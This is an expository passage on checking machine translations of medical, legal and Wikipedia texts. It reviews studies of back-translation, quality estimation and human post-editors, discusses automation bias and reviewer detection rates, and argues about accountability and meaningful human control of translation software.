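Back-translation can also hide an error by correcting it. Translation models favour probable wording, so the software may turn a slightly garbled Spanish sentence into the sensible English one the doctor expects. Harold Somers, a British researcher, showed in 2005 that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could come back perfect. A good translation can also come back garbled, leading the doctor to reject it needlessly.

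Other errors are easier to see in a back-translation. If the Korean leaflet omits the "not" in the line about milk, a faithful back-translation reads "Take these tablets with milk". A follow-up appointment invented in the Korean would normally appear too.

Researchers disagree about how useful this check is. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, accepts Somers's objection but cites newer work in which round-trip scores agree strongly with people's preferences among leading LLMs. Much of the disagreement can be explained by what the scores are used for. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) reviews the research and notes that round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. The scores are therefore more useful to a developer, who can compare two systems by averaging over thousands of sentences, than to a doctor who has to make a decision about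 one sentence.

*IndicDBBench* (2026), which covers Indian languages, reports that its round-trip scores mainly reflected how predictable the sentences were, not how well the software had translated them. Back-translation did expose translations in the wrong language, which QE again missed. The back-translator was set to expect the right language, so it turned these translations into nonsense. An app that detects the language automatically might instead translate them into perfect English and hide the mistake.

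Oksanen found a case where training a back-translator made the check less safe. He trained a small LLM on ten farm machinery manuals to translate other language versions back into English. He then planted errors in translations of two more manuals, for example by weakening "must" to "should" or changing a number. Many of these errors, especially weakened obligations, showed up in the untrained model's back-translations but not in the trained model's, even though training had raised the model's translation-quality scores.

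Because manufacturers reuse text, 69% of the passages in one test manual and 42% in the other also appeared word for word in the training manuals. The model had evidently learned the usual English wording and wrote that instead of translating the error it was given. A hospital that trained a back-translator on its own leaflets could have the same problem. So could a doctor who asks a chatbot for a back-translation in the conversation where he pasted the English, because the chatbot can draw on the original. It is safer to use a separate system that has never seen the English.

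Software can also use back-translation to choose texts for review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. A reviewer who read the fifth whose back-translations differed most from the original would have seen 67% of the translations with major errors. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with risky passages, though, so the figure doesn't predict results on ordinary text. Even in that set, fewer than one in four of the passages she read would have contained a major error.

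### Physicians and discharge instructions

Later studies of these aids build on an experiment in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and gave them 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The researchers had picked more difficult sentences than a normal leaflet would contain. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence.

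The physicians first judged the sentences without help. They then judged the same sentences again, 35 physicians with Google's back-translations and 30 with a quality estimation (QE) label. Each label marked the translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. Three bilingual physicians had already decided which translations were adequate and how much clinical harm each could do.

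Mehandru and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with a score that adds a physician's confidence when their decision is right and subtracts it when wrong. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation (QE), but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

Physicians were more likely to withhold dangerous translations when they had a back-translation than when they had the QE label. For a sentence prescribing two antibiotics, whose Chinese translation carried a high clinical risk, 94% of physicians with the back-translation withheld it, compared with 53% of those with the QE label. The figures were 91% and 37% for a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, and 97% and 80% for a life-threatening error in an epilepsy patient's instructions.

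The QE labels explain much of this. The software labeled both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning, but a sentence can do that and still be unsafe to give to a patient because it names the wrong drug or dose. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate clinical risk, the software gave only two its lowest label and labeled another two fully consistent. Unlike a back-translation, a label gave physicians no text to which they could apply their medical knowledge.

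The physicians with back-translation may also have been more suspicious in general. They did better on the inadequate translations, while those with QE did better on the adequate ones. A physician who rejected every translation would catch every error but also reject every good translation. When a hospital has a translator available, too much suspicion is better than too little, because rejecting a good translation only causes a delay. But if nobody else can translate, the patient may leave with nothing in Chinese.

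The physicians had to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, so less was at stake than in many real decisions. The study covered only one language pair and used software from 2023. It also had no group that judged the sentences twice without help, so practice may account for some of the improvement with quality estimation (QE). Physicians trusted back-translation less than QE, although it was better at alerting them to errors. They rated back-translation 1.6 out of 5 for use in their clinical work and QE 2.6.

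### Four aids compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested a wider range of aids with 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants imagined wanting to pass official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, they decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Then they saw one kind of aid and decided again. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe.

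One group saw colours marking suspected errors in the Spanish. A second read an LLM's short explanation of the translation's quality, and a third read a back-translation. The last group saw a table of questions about the English text. Each question had two answers from an LLM, one based on the original and one based on the back-translation, and colours showed whether they matched.

| Aid | Correct decisions, before and after | Confidence-weighted score, before and after | Unsafe translations held back | Safe translations shared |
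|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3%, 64.7% | 0.16, 0.24 | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| LLM explanation | 63.4%, 69.3% | 0.23, 0.35 | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Back-translation | 60.3%, 71.6% | 0.19, 0.39 | 62.2% | 80.5% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9%, 76.5% | 0.28, 0.49 | 68.7% | 84.8% |

Ki and colleagues took the confidence-weighted score from the physician study, and here it runs from –1 to 1. The last two columns give results with the aid. Without any aid, participants held back 50.9% of the unsafe translations and shared 73.3% of the safe ones.

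Highlights did not significantly improve accuracy. A participant who learns that a Spanish word is wrong still doesn't know what it means or whether the mistake matters. Explanations solved that problem, but after reading them, participants changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the tables.

The group that saw the question-answer tables had the highest final accuracy, but it was already ahead before it saw them. Back-translation raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the tables by 10.6, and the difference in final accuracy between the two was not statistically significant. The tables also can't reveal an error that back-translation hides, because half of their answers come from the back-translation. If the question were "When should the patient call?", both answers would mention discharge from the wound.

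The test probably made back-translation look more effective than it is in practice. Researchers had created most of the unsafe translations by introducing one serious change, such as an omission or an altered word, into good Spanish. A back-translator will usually carry such a change into English. Errors made by translation software may be harder to expose, especially if the same software does the back-translation and confuses the same two senses of a word.

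Even under these conditions, participants with the best aid shared almost a third of the unsafe translations. English and Spanish also have many similar words, which gives a monolingual reader clues that Korean would not.

### Learning from experience

Users might learn where a system tends to fail if they saw enough of its mistakes. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* with 45 people who read English translations of spoken French. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional for retranslation. Software then used the finished text to answer a question. Participants earned points if the answer was right and lost points for each sentence they had sent.

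People with intermediate or fluent French improved over the 16 rounds, but those with only basic French did not, and they tended to send more sentences as the game went on. They received feedback after every round, which doctors seldom get.

Some participants saw highlights on suspected errors. Their texts led to the right answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 64.6% without help, but they earned the lowest scores because they sent almost anything highlighted for retranslation and the game charged for each request. The same strategy may be a good one in a hospital, where an unnecessary retranslation costs some money and a missed error can injure a patient. The groups were small, with four to seven people at each level of French, and the highlighting software had a correct English version to work from, which a hospital ward would not have.

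### What a monolingual user can decide

Monolingual users can rely on these aids more to stop a translation than to approve one. If a back-translation tells patients to take their tablets with milk, the doctor has a good reason to withhold the leaflet. A back-translation that looks right makes an error less likely, but a considerable risk can remain. With $e$ again the share of texts with a serious error, $c$ the share of those that the user holds back and $g$ the share of good texts that she passes, the chance that a text she has passed is wrong is

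$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)\,g}.$$

Suppose 4% of texts are unsafe and users perform as they did in Ki and colleagues' study. Among the texts they pass, 2.7% would be unsafe with no aid, 1.9% with back-translation and 1.5% with question-answer tables. Even the best aid would cut the original 4% risk by less than two-thirds. Users with back-translation would also hold back about a fifth of the good texts.

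That reduction may be enough for a note about visiting hours, where a mistake would mean a wasted trip. A doctor can also check doses and dates directly in the Korean, because Korean leaflets normally use the same digits as English ones. If the back-translation looks odd, he can rewrite the English and try again. Changing "discharge from the wound" to "fluid leaking from the wound" removes the ambiguity, but he has to notice it first. In an emergency, there may be no time for a better check.

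Someone who reads both languages should compare the texts of discharge instructions, consent forms and asylum statements, and American hospitals must already by law use a qualified translator for such material. Software that compares the texts is not yet a full substitute. Oksanen trained a separate LLM to compare the English manuals with their translations, and it found most of the planted errors. But when he checked its alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false. A manager who reads no Finnish can't tell which alerts are false, so she would still need someone who reads it to check them.

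When an asylum applicant's translated statement contradicts their interview, a bilingual reader should compare the translation with the original before officials treat the contradiction as evidence that the applicant lied.

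## How well qualified reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer who reads both Korean and English can compare the leaflet with its source, but she may still overlook the missing "not". The second premise of the argument from machine error, that a process with a qualified human makes fewer serious errors, depends on how often she finds such mistakes. In two controlled studies, people who read both languages corrected between 44% and 72% of the errors that researchers tracked, which is below the made-up figure of 80% in the earlier ward examples.

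### Three ways to miss an error

Automation bias, anchoring and fatigue can each lead a reviewer to release a faulty leaflet, and they call for different remedies.

A reviewer with automation bias trusts the software too much to check its output. After two hundred good leaflets, she reads the Korean translation, finds it sensible and doesn't open the English original. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes the same habit in other fields, where people follow an AI system's suggestion without looking for more information. It also describes the opposite fault, where people ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. A post-editor like this would rewrite correct sentences, which takes time and can introduce errors.

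Anchoring affects reviewers who do check. They read the source with the draft's interpretation already in mind. A translator working from scratch on the leaflet's line about dizziness has to choose between its two meanings, so she has a good chance of noticing the ambiguity. A reviewer who has just read a Korean version with one of those meanings may look at the English, see that it can be read that way, and move on.

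Fatigue is worst when errors are rare. If 4% of leaflets contain one serious error and each leaflet has 20 sentences, a reviewer meets one serious error in every 500 sentences on average. She may intend to compare them all, but her attention will probably drift long before she reaches an error.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and similar systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to monitor it and take over when it fails. She cited research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. People also lose skills they seldom use.

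A post-editor has more to do than a plant operator, because most drafts need some changes. As the software improves, though, she reads longer stretches of correct text between errors, and she may catch a smaller share of them. Fluency adds to the difficulty. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* quotes a BBC interview in which Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, says AI text now sounds so natural that errors are much harder to spot. She found an AI translation in which the Greek letter μ, for micro, had become "milli".

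### Thirteen planted errors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar et al., 2025) tested how well professionals find serious errors and whether highlighting suspicious words helps. Twenty-four translators post-edited Italian or Dutch machine translations of 64 English medical abstracts and social media posts. Each translator worked through about 8,700 words. All were native speakers of the target language, and almost all had more than two years of professional experience.

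Three translators in each language worked without highlights. The others saw highlights from one of three sources: a trained QE model, the translation system's uncertainty about its words, or the changes professional editors had earlier made to the same drafts. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, for example by removing a negation, swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
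|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Earlier editors' changes | 65% | 63% |
| Trained QE model | 62% | 60% |
| Translation system's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

The six professional translators without highlights each had 13 errors to correct, and together they corrected 34 out of 78. Wrong acronyms were the hardest, with one corrected out of 24. For the other errors, they corrected 33 out of 54. Three of the six translators restored the missing negation, which is the leaflet's mistake about milk, though this is a very small sample.

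The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages, but translators corrected only 60% of them, and only two of six restored the negation. They had some reason to ignore the highlights, which covered 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch and mostly marked wording they thought needed no change. One translator called them "more of an eye distraction". The uncertainty method may also do worse on real errors. The translation system had not generated the planted words, so its uncertainty was more likely to be high for them than for its own mistakes.

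Annotators also counted the errors in a sample of 148 segments before and after editing. The machine drafts contained 94 major errors across the two languages. Editing without highlights cut these by just over half, to an average of 43, including any errors the translators added. With highlights based on earlier editors' changes, 38 remained. With the two kinds of automatic highlights, 58 and 60 remained. Automatic highlights therefore helped with planted errors but not with major errors in general. Each group had only three translators per language, so one careless translator could account for much of the difference.

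The highlights also changed how people worked. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them, mainly in the highlighted parts. That suggests a form of automation bias in which translators take the absence of a highlight as a sign that the sentence is fine. Consistent with this, only three of the six translators who used the QE model corrected a planted addition that it had failed to highlight, while all six who had no highlights corrected it. Most translators believed that highlights hadn't influenced their editing, so a hospital can't rely on its reviewers to report this problem.

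Sarti and colleagues chose difficult texts and an open translation model weaker than today's best systems. Their editing tool had no glossary or spell-checker, which probably made the acronyms harder. But errors were far more common than on a ward with good software, so the translators had less reason to lose concentration. If a ward's reviewer read all 1,000 sentences in the earlier example but also caught only 44% of the serious errors, she would miss about 17 of the 30, instead of six.

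### Knowing the subject and knowing the language

Reviewers may miss some errors because they lack subject knowledge. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who edited French machine translations of English research abstracts on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. One group had 16 specialists in the field, whom the researchers encouraged to edit abstracts of their own publications. The other had four people from a pool of translators, linguists, and students and professors of translation. The researchers then annotated the abstracts that both groups had edited.

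| | Specialists | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| New errors in text that had been correct | 33 | 26 |

Both groups introduced about 13 new errors for every 100 they corrected. Review still helped a great deal because the drafts had so many errors. With a nearly perfect draft, new errors on this scale could cancel much of the benefit. The counts include trivial faults, so they don't show how many serious errors remained.

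This gap doesn't show that a hospital should replace its translators with pharmacists. An author who edits her own abstract knows what she meant, an advantage ordinary reviewers lack. The specialists also had a much lighter workload. Over the whole project, the 16 specialists edited 95 machine translations, or about six each, while the other four people edited 242, or about 60 each. Fatigue and the habits of four individuals could each explain part of the gap.

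The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Specialists used better terminology than translators and linguists but distorted or omitted more of the content. In a hospital, we might expect a bilingual pharmacist to correct a wrong drug name and a translator to notice a missing warning. Under ISO 17100, the subject specialist reads only the translation, so a specialist who can also read the source language doesn't use that skill.

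Automatic scores showed almost none of this improvement. Minder and colleagues also measured the editing with a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, and scores rose by less than one point in either group. Human annotators gave the drafts an average of 62 out of 100, compared with 87 after editing by specialists and 78 after editing by the others. Sarti and colleagues found a similar gap on medical texts, where their metric showed no improvement but annotators saw a large one. A manager who judged reviewers by such metrics could wrongly conclude that they contributed nothing.

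### When a person improves on the machine

Evidence from outside translation is less favourable to reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Their analysis appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 28 October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024). They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

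On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = –0.23). The first result matters to an organisation that must use a person anyway and is deciding whether to provide AI software. The second is more relevant to a hospital that already has a machine draft and needs to know whether a reviewer would improve it.

Whether the combination helped depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the two together did better than either (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI beat people alone, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = –0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single experiment:

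| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when it is right. If the same holds for translation, a reviewer helps as long as she judges doubtful sentences better than the software does. It is no longer certain that she does on general texts, where the best systems now roughly match human translators, but it remains plausible for medical instructions and for languages with little training data.

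The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and AI led to losses when people chose between fixed options (*g* = –0.27) and to a small gain, possibly due to chance, when they created something, such as a text (*g* = 0.19). This gives a hospital a weak reason to let its reviewers edit the text, which is partly creation, rather than only approve or reject it.

The experiments are a limited guide to translation. Most predate current LLMs, and they measured average performance rather than rare, dangerous mistakes. A translation reviewer can also check her judgement against the source, while someone guessing whether a hotel review is fake has nothing comparable. The two later studies of post-editing are more encouraging, since the drafts improved substantially in both. But Sarti, Minder and their colleagues used translation systems that left many errors to fix, so their results don't show whether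 reviewers also improve the output of the strongest systems.

### Ten thousand Wikipedia articles

Wikipedia offers evidence from outside the laboratory. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate articles from one language edition to another with AI. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reported in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post on a Wikimedia movement blog, that 80 translators had published 10,000 articles in three years. Each translator chooses an article, has software draft the translation, checks the facts, citations and wording, and publishes it under her own account. More experienced translators occasionally review a sample.

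In late 2025, OKA compared AI drafts with the published versions of 119 articles in ten language pairs. The translators spent 1,068 hours on the articles, about nine hours each, and changed 27% of the AI-generated text. Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems that the AI had introduced and 26% with weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original.

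Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish such drafts unreviewed. The figures support him, even allowing for his reporting on his own organisation. But they don't show that the reviewed articles were accurate, because comparing drafts with published versions reveals only the errors that translators corrected. An invented sentence that a translator overlooked would appear in both versions and not be counted. To estimate the share of errors that translators caught, OKA would have needed independent reviewers to search the published articles for remaining errors.

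Wikipedia's volunteer editors have caught some errors in AI translations by checking the cited sources. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported in March 2026 that a translated draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and added sentences that had no source. In the article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited sources on unrelated subjects.

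OKA's translators were supposed to check every sentence and citation, so these were failures of review as well as translation. In what Zimmermann calls the most serious case, the translator deliberately added content that was not in the original, with an irrelevant citation. He thinks the AI draft made that bad decision easier to overlook. Comparing the two language versions would expose the added content, but someone has to consult the cited book to find out whether a citation is genuine.

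The editors still allow OKA's translations. Under their new rule, if an OKA translator receives four justified warnings within six months for content that its sources don't support, they block the translator as soon as they find another example. They may then delete the translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. OKA told its translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they had not checked by hand. It also began testing a second LLM that compares the translation with the original, and is considering having translators review one another's work before publication.

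It is unclear how common the errors were. Zimmermann says people flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for problems of this kind. But someone has to check an article before flagging it, and few readers look up a cited page. Lebleu's spot check was not limited to the worst cases, but it covered just a few articles, and Lebleu published no error rate. Checking every cited source in a few hundred random articles would measure the error rate much better than either of these.

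*The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) gives a more favourable account of a much larger programme, Wikipedia's own translation tool, which shows an editor the original article beside a machine draft to revise before publishing. In January 2019, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, added Google Translate to the tool. Zhu and Walker compared languages that gained access with languages that Google did not yet support, using data on 540,488 translated articles from 2017 to 2020. By the end of that period, Google Translate had increased the number of translations by 139% in the languages that had it. Editors deleted a smaller share of translated articles than before, and scores for features such as references and section structure rose slightly.

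Those results show that people using better software could produce many more articles that the community accepted. They give little evidence of whether the articles were faithful to the originals. A fluent article with a reversed fact and a full set of references would score well for structure, and editors would probably not delete it. Better fluency might have lowered the deletion rate by making errors harder to see. The data also predate LLMs and exclude translations into English, which are what the complaints about OKA's work concern.

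Relying on the community to find errors works less well on Wikipedias in small languages. Before 2019, translations already made up 15% to 20% of the Lao, Punjabi and Hakka Chinese editions. Zhu and Walker note that a community with few editors may be unable to keep up with a surge of machine drafts. An error in one of its articles could go uncorrected for years.

### Pay, time and language skill

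According to 404 Media, an OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour at full hours. The expected workload was 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on length, which leaves two to eight hours for each. The articles in OKA's own study took about nine hours on average, so the study's results may describe more careful work than usual. But the advertisement gives OKA's total output as just over 1,500 articles, so it is probably some years old and may not reflect current conditions.

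Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. Hourly pay removes one incentive to hurry, since translators earn nothing extra by skipping the citations. He also said some of the faulty work came from people with unusually high output for the hours they worked, which he attributed to enthusiasm rather than pressure from OKA. Whatever their reason for hurrying, these translators may have made errors because they spent too little time on each article.

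Wikipedia's editors also complained that many OKA translators clearly had very poor English and either didn't read through their work or couldn't see the problems in it. Someone with weak English may accept a fluent English draft because it reads better than anything they could write. Similarly, in the museum experiment with Spanish messages, only visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of meaning.

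None of this evidence separates the effects of pay, deadlines and language skills. A test would need to give the same drafts to translators who differ in each. But low pay and poor language skills can't fully explain the missed errors, because the experienced native speakers Sarti and colleagues employed still missed more than half of the planted errors when working without highlights.

Pay probably has more effect on who is available to do the work. In a survey by DIK, a Swedish trade union, 46% of translators said AI was pushing down their pay, and a third had changed careers or considered it, according to Realtid. If experienced translators leave, hospitals will have to choose reviewers from a smaller and perhaps less skilled group. The American rule that requires a qualified translator does not set a rate of pay.

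### Raising the detection rate

A hospital can measure its reviewers' detection rate by copying the design of *QE4PE*. The hospital plants known errors in some drafts, counts how many each reviewer corrects, and uses software to remove the rest before a leaflet goes out. This may also reduce fatigue, since reviewers who expect to find errors have more reason to stay alert. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, while 80 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 71% to 87%. The errors should also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who is good at spotting swapped numbers may still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

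Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers missed errors independently. In the group that worked without highlights, a translator missed 56% of the planted errors on average. If two translators' misses were unrelated, both would miss about 32%. Based on the results for each error, two randomly chosen members of the group would both miss about 39%, because some errors were hard for everybody. For example, all six translators missed the same three wrong acronyms.

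The calculation mixes Italian and Dutch translators and assumes that both readers start from the same machine draft. In ordinary revision, the second reader sees a text that a colleague has already approved, so she may trust it more and catch fewer errors. A hospital could get more from a second reader by not showing her the first reader's changes, or by choosing someone with different knowledge, such as a bilingual pharmacist to follow a translator. A program that compares the acronyms in the original and the translation would be a cheaper way to catch some of the errors everybody missed.

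The evidence on review time is mixed. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the drafts. But the faster translators may have been more skilled, so the finding doesn't show that the same translator could work in half the time without missing more errors. A minimum time is still useful for identifying approvals given without a full review. At 250 words a minute, it takes nearly two and a half minutes just to read a 300-word leaflet and a translation of similar length, so an approval after 30 seconds means that the reviewer didn't read both. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open without working on it.

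Reading the source first is a plausible remedy for anchoring. Before opening the Korean translation, the reviewer would note the dose, the interval, each "not" and any ambiguous sentence, then check how the translation handles them. Neither post-editing study varied the reading order, so neither measured how many more errors this would catch. The ward could easily test it by planting errors and having the same reviewers read the source first on some days and the translation first on others.

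## The argument from responsibility

The errors that reviewers miss count against human oversight only if its purpose is to catch errors. Another argument, that oversight is an obligation, doesn't depend on error rates. According to this argument, someone must be accountable for high-stakes communication, and because software can't be accountable, a person must take part.

A court case is a better test of the argument than the leaflet, because courts exist partly to settle who is responsible for what. Suppose a Korean-speaking woman gives the police a written statement about a fight outside a restaurant. One line translates literally as "was holding a knife". Korean speakers often leave out the subject when it seems obvious, but English normally needs one, so the software translates the line as "He was holding a knife". The court takes "he" to mean the defendant, who also speaks only Korean.

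### Liability, answerability and duty

If the witness meant somebody else, the defendant might want compensation, an explanation, or an assurance that the translator was impartial. Each corresponds to a different kind of responsibility.

Someone is legally liable when the law can punish them or make them pay, and this doesn't always require fault. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some forms, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple kind of causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. A legislature could therefore make the police force liable for the mistranslation even if nobody there had read the Korean.

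Answerability means giving reasons for what one did and making amends. A translator could explain in court why she wrote "he", admit that the word isn't in the Korean, and correct it. Money alone doesn't provide answerability, since the police could settle a claim without explaining the word. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) discusses an earlier warning by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that answerability is hard to establish for computer systems, partly because so many people build them and everyone can blame the computer.

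Professional duty is what a translator owes because of her occupation, before anything has gone wrong. Codes for court interpreters commonly require accuracy, impartiality and confidentiality. The translator owes accuracy to the court rather than to whichever side is paying, so she should point out the missing subject even if the police would prefer her not to.

### A translator that never errs

An argument that doesn't depend on error rates should still hold if the rate falls to zero. If a machine never mistranslated, and everyone knew this, it would mark the line about the knife as having no stated subject, and the defendant would have no mistranslation to be compensated for.

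Some choices would remain, though. Suppose the witness also reports that the defendant shouted a common Korean retort that literally means "Do you want to die?" Friends say it as a joke, but it can also be a threat. The machine could translate it literally or more mildly, as "Are you asking for trouble?", and neither would clearly be a mistake. A jury might react very differently to the two. Postigo Pinazo and Parrilla Gómez (2026), in *Beyond the hype*, argue that power, trust and accountability shape how language works in courts, hospitals and asylum offices, and that language there is performative, meaning that people use it to do things as well as to convey information. Making a threat is a clear example. The defendant can reasonably demand that somebody defend a choice of words that counts against him, even if it wasn't an error.

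This supports the premise that someone must be able to answer for the translation. But he needs that person only for the lines he disputes, and an expert who first read the statement during the trial could answer for them.

The defendant's claim to a human interpreter in the courtroom is a separate matter. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, defendants who can't follow the language of the court have a right to an interpreter. The Convention dates from 1950, when only a person could interpret, so its wording doesn't settle whether the interpreter must be human. Besides translating, a good interpreter may notice, for instance, that the defendant is nodding without understanding, and tell the judge. If a machine could do all this too, he would lose only the company of a person who speaks his language. That may matter a great deal if he is frightened, but his claim is then to human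 support, which someone other than an interpreter could provide.

The defendant has a much stronger claim to human judges. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites work suggesting that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Deciding whether the defendant meant to threaten someone involves that kind of analysis, while translating the word for "knife" doesn't, and translating the retort falls somewhere in between.

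A signature on an ordinary translation indicates that somebody has checked it, identifies a person to question, and gives that person a reason to be careful. If a machine translated perfectly, neither the check nor the care would be necessary. The court would still need to know that the English was a translation of this particular statement and that nobody had altered it since, but a clerk who reads no Korean could certify both.

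The premise that software can't answer for anything doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. The machine could generate a reason for choosing the milder phrase, but that reason might not describe the calculation that produced the phrase. It could also generate an apology, but it has no money to pay the defendant and no licence to lose. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because nobody can hold non-human entities to account in a way that serves justice. Companies are a partial exception because they can be fined, but people own and run them.

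The argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. If someone must answer for the statement, a person must be responsible somewhere in the process, but that doesn't require a person to read every translation before anyone uses it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most developed account of what the responsible person must be able to do. They wrote about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted "meaningful human control" over these weapons but had no detailed theory of what it was. The two philosophers proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, and suggested that both also apply outside warfare.

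The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The test is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky as a wolf if the husky had been photographed in snow. "He was holding a knife" could be correct in the same accidental way. If the software wrote "he" because its training text mentions men with knives more often than women, it would have written "he" even if the witness had meant a woman. The translation then fails the tracking condition even if the defendant really was holding the knife.

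The system must also track the court's reasons. A court wants to keep a witness's hesitations and gaps because they help it judge how sure she is, but software designed for business letters may smooth them out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the condition doesn't settle whose reasons count. For example, the prosecutor may be happy with "he", while the defence wants the gap marked.

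The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the software guesses missing subjects, but assume that the police check for this. The detective knows that she is responsible for the file, but believes the software is as good as an interpreter. Neither the engineers nor the detective meets the whole condition, so there is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

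A qualified translator could close the gap if she knew about the guessing and accepted responsibility for the statement, but the detective couldn't do so by clicking "approve". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, because a person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters.

They also argue that control can be distant from the outcome in time or place. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he earlier decided to drink, even if he was too drunk to avoid it when it happened. Similarly, a head of translation could test the software on Korean statements, forbid its use where a missing subject might matter, train the detectives and accept responsibility for the results. If she skipped the tests, a later mistake would trace back to her. The supplier would have duties too, since designers must not make it unduly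 difficult for users to find out whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

On this account, a court can have meaningful control over machine translation without a reviewer for every statement. But a manager who merely signs the contract isn't enough, because tracing requires someone who is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards. The two conditions also don't guarantee good conduct, since a police force that knowingly used poor software to get convictions could meet both.

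### What translators' and interpreters' bodies recommend

Professional bodies usually ask for more than this. The American Translators Association and the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators recommend that human translators review all AI-generated translations for accuracy and completeness, according to *The Loop We Didn't Choose* (Vlachopoulos, 2026), the introduction to a journal issue on interpreting and AI. The European Language Council's 2025 guidance is less absolute, advising organisations to consider who would be liable for poor output and to use professionals where data protection, high quality and nuance matter.

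These recommendations rest largely on the fact that machines make errors, since nobody would need to review a translation for accuracy and completeness if the machine never erred. Vlachopoulos uses tests at the World Health Organization to illustrate the lack of accountability when no human is involved. Only one of 90 machine interpretations passed, and in one case "hepatitis" became "Ebola". These failures are a strong reason for the organisation's decision to allow AI interpreting only in internal meetings under strict human supervision, but better software would remove that reason.

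Interpreters also seem to worry more about quality than about accountability. Vlachopoulos describes a survey of 49 experienced interpreters in Greece, Cyprus and Italy, in which 77.6% named AI's inability to adapt to context as a main limitation and 46.9% identified a gap in accountability.

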